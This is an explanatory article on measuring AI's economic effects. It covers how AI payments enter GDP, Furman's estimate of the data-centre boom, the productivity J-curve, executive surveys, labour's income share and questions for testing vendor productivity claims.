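Even when employees make good use of the time AI saves them, a firm's output may not increase if the next stage of the work cannot keep up. If an insurer's clerks use AI to prepare 60 claims a day instead of 50, but the doctor who approves them can review only 50, the insurer still settles 50 a day and the queue grows by ten a day. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve economists, gives such bottlenecks as one reason why gains in experiments may not increase a firm's output.

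Some gains to customers don't appear in the statistics. A bank's AI might take two minutes to answer a question that used to require 20 minutes on hold. The customer saves 18 minutes, but GDP doesn't include customers' time. A clearer report doesn't count as more output either, unless the client pays more for it or statisticians adjust for its quality.

Lower prices can completely hide a productivity gain. Suppose a translator charges $100 for a job that takes two hours. With AI the job takes 1.2 hours, and competition pushes the price down to $60. The translator now completes 67% more jobs per hour but still earns $50 an hour. If statisticians miss the fall in price, they will find no productivity gain. Soto and colleagues warn that this can happen in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue.

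### How AI payments enter GDP

GDP is the sum of the value that each business adds, which is its sales minus what it buys from other businesses to make its product. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) traces AI payments through the national accounts. How a payment is counted depends on who pays and what they are paying for.

| Payment | Treatment in the US accounts | Direct effect on GDP |
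|---|---|---|
| A consumer subscribes to ChatGPT | Consumption | Raises it |
| A car maker buys subscriptions for its staff | Purchased input | None |
| An AI company rents computing to train a model | Investment in research | Raises it |
| A foreign firm rents computing in an American data centre | Export | Raises it |
| A cloud company puts up a data centre building | Investment | Raises it |
| A cloud company buys servers made in Mexico | Investment, minus an equal import | Almost none |

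National accounts treat a firm's token bill as an intermediate input, like a car maker's subscriptions. If an accountancy firm pays an American AI supplier $50,000, the firm's value added falls by $50,000, and the combined value added of the AI supplier and the businesses that supply it rises by the same amount. GDP changes only if the accountancy firm then produces more. The $280 billion that Barrero and colleagues expect firms to spend on AI in 2026 is therefore not a $280 billion addition to GDP.

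Statisticians subtract imports when calculating GDP because investment includes equipment made in other countries. This correction is large for AI. Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment seemed to add more than one percentage point to American growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points after they subtracted imported technology. Technology investment supplied around a fifth of growth over the first nine months of that year, although some commentators had credited it with nearly all of that growth.

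A later estimate by Soto and colleagues is higher. They attributed about 0.73 percentage points of the first quarter's 2.1% annualised growth to AI spending, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Their total includes all business software and power facilities, much of which is unrelated to AI.

Researchers have had to use broad categories because the US economic accounts have no separate line for AI, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. They estimated AI's effects indirectly from industry data. Their main model suggested that AI raises productivity and saves inputs, but the result was less robust when they changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread.

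### Furman's estimate of the boom

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate how the data centre boom changed GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP for American producers. In the model, the boom also raised GDP by about 0.3%.

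Furman found that the boom in share prices that accompanied data centre spending had a larger economic effect than the spending itself. Together, they raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. Data centre spending alone accounted for about 0.1 points of the fall in unemployment.

Furman's 0.3% refers to the level of GDP, whereas the 0.73 points for the first quarter is an annualised growth rate, which over a single quarter adds only about 0.18% to the level. Furman also counts a narrower range of spending and allows for the Federal Reserve raising interest rates in response, which discourages other investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

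These figures don't measure what firms gain from using AI. Building a data centre raises GDP by the same amount even if it stands empty afterwards. Furman left any productivity gains out of the simulation and described the signs of them as "debatable and not large". In July, 冯迪凡's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, reported Furman's guess that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019.

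### More output per hour, but no more profit

Labour productivity can rise even when a firm gains nothing, because hours are the only cost it includes. In the next example, a firm installs computing equipment that costs $100,000 a year and cuts its paid hours by a tenth.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold at $15 each | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Hours worked | 20,000 | 18,000 |
| Labour at $50 an hour | $1,000,000 | $900,000 |
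| Equipment and computing | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| Total cost | $1,400,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Profit | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Units per hour | 5.00 | 5.56 |
| Units per $100 of all inputs | 7.14 | 7.14 |

Output per hour rises by 11%. Total factor productivity (last row) and profit don't change, because the firm has replaced labour with computing that costs exactly as much.

If the firm rents the AI instead, the $100,000 becomes a purchased input. Sales per hour still rise by 11%, but value added per hour rises by only 3.7%, from $75.00 to $77.78. Surveys that measure productivity as sales per employee would record the larger gain, because they don't subtract the AI bill.

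This affects the results of *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), for which Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 American finance executives near the end of 2025. They split the productivity growth that executives attributed to AI into a part due to more capital per worker, about 15% on average, and a remainder, which they call revenue-based total factor productivity. In the example with rented AI, their method would put roughly 7 percentage points of the gain in that remainder, although the firm is no more efficient than before. They acknowledge that the remainder can reflect changes in purchased inputs and prices as well as efficiency.

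Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that the growth in American labour productivity in 2024 and 2025 had not come from total factor productivity, and that growth in total factor productivity had turned negative in 2026. If Mihov's calculation is right, Americans produced more per hour because they had more equipment, not because they or their employers had become more efficient.

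### The productivity J-curve

Optimists have good reason to expect disappointing figures at first, because new technology often needs investment that statisticians don't record, such as reorganising work and training staff. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argued in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that this makes productivity look too low while firms are investing and too high when the investment pays off. The name describes the graph, which dips before it rises.

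Suppose 100 employees produce $10 million of services a year. Five of them then stop serving customers for a year to clean up records and rewrite procedures so that AI can use them. Measured output falls to $9.5 million, and measured productivity falls by 5%. But if the improved records and procedures are worth $500,000, true output is still $10 million and productivity hasn't fallen.

Two years later the five are back at their old jobs, and with the new procedures the firm produces $10.3 million. Measured productivity is 8.4% above its low but only 3% above its starting level. Statisticians would treat the whole recovery as an improvement in efficiency, because they recorded no investment that could have produced it.

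This explanation fits some of AI's set-up costs better than others. National accounts already count software that a firm buys or writes for itself as investment, but not the cost of training staff and redesigning work.

In a recent firm-level study, Baslandze and colleagues asked executives how much AI had changed revenue and headcount, and calculated from the answers that it had raised revenue per employee by 0.6% in 2025. When asked directly how much AI had raised output per worker, the executives gave higher figures. The researchers think the gap reflects improvements that have not yet produced revenue.

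In support, they note that the gains executives reported directly for 2025 were close to the gains implied by their revenue and headcount forecasts for 2026, about 1.8% on average, as would be expected if revenue lags by a year. But both figures come from the same executives, so the match may show only that the executives believe in a delay. People also overestimate how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's trial did when they thought it had sped them up.

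The next rounds of the survey could help distinguish between these explanations. If executives look back on 2026 and report changes in revenue and headcount that imply a gain near 1.8%, the delay was probably real. If the implied gain is still 0.6% and they now expect the 1.8% in 2027, optimism is the better explanation. A stricter test would follow firms that spent heavily on training and reorganisation. If the J-curve applies, their productivity should first fall behind that of similar firms and later overtake it. If it is still level or behind several years after the spending has ended, the J-curve does not describe AI's effect at those firms. The test needs a time limit of this kind because any disappointing figure could otherwise be attributed to the early part of the curve.

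The J-curve also can't explain flat productivity at a firm that has invested nothing. Baslandze and colleagues found that the typical large firm expected to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026 and the typical small firm $357, mostly on subscriptions, services and training. Most AI users in the North Carolina survey had not changed their operations.

Furman's description of the economy, as Yicai reported it, is consistent with two explanations of small gains: hidden investment and little use of AI. In his account, some firms have hired people to work out how to use AI and have become less productive for now, while perhaps a tenth have learned to use it well and have gained a lot. Most have hardly begun to use it, and for them little use is a simpler explanation than hidden investment.

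### What executives have seen and what they expect

The broadest survey of firms is *Firm Data on AI*, which central banks and universities in four countries carried out between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 89% of executives, and 91% of those in the United States, had seen no effect from AI on productivity over the previous three years. The average gain across all firms was 0.29%, so the firms that noticed a change must have gained about 2.6% on average.

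The averages are approximate because executives chose from ranges. The researchers counted every gain of less than 5% as 2.5%.

Executives expected AI to raise productivity over the next three years by 1.4% on average, and by 2.25% in the United States. The US figure is about 0.75% a year, which is half of what Goldman's economists forecast in 2023 for the years after widespread adoption, but more than ten times Acemoglu's estimate for total factor productivity.

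A gain of 2.25% would only just pay for the AI. At $108,000 a year for a full-time worker, the full gain would be worth about $2,430 a year per employee. American executives expected to spend an average of $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026 alone. The comparison is rough, because the two averages weight firms differently and extra sales can be worth more or less than saved labour. But these executives don't seem to expect a large net saving within three years.

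Executives have a good record of forecasting their own companies' sales and headcount a year ahead. That is a reason to take their answers seriously, but it doesn't show whether they can tell how much of a change is due to AI. Their views also change quickly. British executives raised their three-year forecast from 1.5% to 1.9% in less than a year.

The survey predates most of the spending on agents in 2026. Barrero and colleagues wrote in July that they planned to update it very soon, with more central banks taking part. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors. This is further evidence that managers have become more enthusiastic, but it is weak evidence of actual gains, because companies have a strong incentive to tell investors that their AI spending is working.

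### Official productivity and labour's share of income

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour at American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years. Furman told Yicai in July that productivity had also grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, so growth in the latest year was no faster than the average over a period that began almost three years before ChatGPT's release.

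A productivity boom caused by AI should have accelerated as more firms adopted the technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI. Soto and colleagues found faster productivity growth in the industries most exposed to AI, such as information and finance. But the differences between industries had been fairly steady over time, and a widening gap would have been better evidence that AI was responsible.

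*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a research review that aleximas updates, at first found no sign of AI in the national data. aleximas changed that view in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the official figures. The revision may have revealed a real gain, but weaker growth since then makes it harder to argue that AI is driving a boom.

Fortune (2026) reported in May that researchers at the San Francisco Fed had compared the present with the mid-1990s, when the coming productivity boom was not yet visible in the data. They wrote that an AI boom might likewise "only become clear in retrospect". The comparison offers some support for optimism, but the data would look much the same now if no boom were coming.

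It is easier to rule out a large effect from AI using the official figures than to detect a small one. If AI had added 1.5 percentage points to growth over the past year, productivity would have grown by only 0.6% without it, and that slump would need another explanation. An effect of 0.1 points, close to what executives reported for the past three years, would be too small to distinguish from the effects of ordinary changes in sales, hiring and investment. The figures are therefore compatible with useful savings at a minority of firms.

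Labour's share of income is falling. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to a December report by International Business Times. The share falls whenever total income grows faster than total pay. AI can cause this by replacing workers, but also in other ways, so the decline alone does not show that AI is replacing workers.

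A fall in labour's share of national income can have several causes, which the national figure can't separate. Suppose national income is $1,000 and employees receive $510 of it. If chipmakers and cloud companies then earn an extra $30 from the AI boom and pay $5 of that to their staff, labour's share drops from 51% to 50%, although nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut. Replacing workers with AI would also lower the share, as would higher profits unrelated to AI.

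### Do heavy AI spenders grow faster?

Ramp has found that the firms on its platform that spend heavily on AI grew their revenue faster than other firms, but this comparison doesn't measure the return on that spending.

Firms that are already growing may buy more AI, which can make AI look like the cause of their growth. A venture-backed software company, for example, would probably grow faster than a plumbing firm even without AI. In the study of hiring by Kharazian and colleagues, the heavy spenders on AI were expanding faster than other firms before they adopted it. *Firm Data on AI* shows a similar pattern in Britain, where AI users tended to be larger and more productive, and to have had faster productivity growth in 2025.

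At start-ups that sell AI products, revenue growth increases the AI bill, so the two rise together even if AI saves the firm's own employees no time.

Revenue figures also don't include the cost of AI. Suppose two firms each start with $10 million of revenue. The first spends $50,000 on AI and grows by 10%, while the second spends $1.5 million and grows by 20%. The second firm earns $1 million more revenue than the first but spends $1.45 million more on AI. Even if AI caused all of the extra growth, and the extra sales cost nothing else to supply, the second firm is $450,000 worse off than the first that year.

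A better test would compare firms that had been growing at the same rate, to see whether profit after AI costs rose more at those that then spent heavily on AI. The study by Aldasoro and colleagues accounts for better firms being more likely to adopt AI, but the gain it found is in labour productivity, which can rise without profit rising.

### Four questions to ask about a productivity figure

Suppose an AI supplier advertises that sales per employee rose by 5% in a year at the firms that use its product. At a firm with sales of $200,000 per employee, that is an extra $10,000 per employee. Four questions help to establish how much of the increase the AI caused. The answers here are invented.

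1. What is in the numerator? Sales can rise because prices do. If 3 points of the rise came from price increases that the firms would have made anyway, $4,000 is left.
2. Who is in the sample? The supplier may have counted only the firms that kept its product. If a quarter of buyers cancelled, and their sales rose only with prices, the average gain for all buyers is $3,000.
3. What is the comparison? Similar firms that never bought the product may have grown too. If their sales per employee rose by 0.5% after price increases, that accounts for $1,000, which leaves $2,000.
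4. Did anyone subtract the cost of the AI? If these firms spent $2,068 per employee, the average that American executives expected for 2026, the gain of $2,000 becomes a loss of $68.
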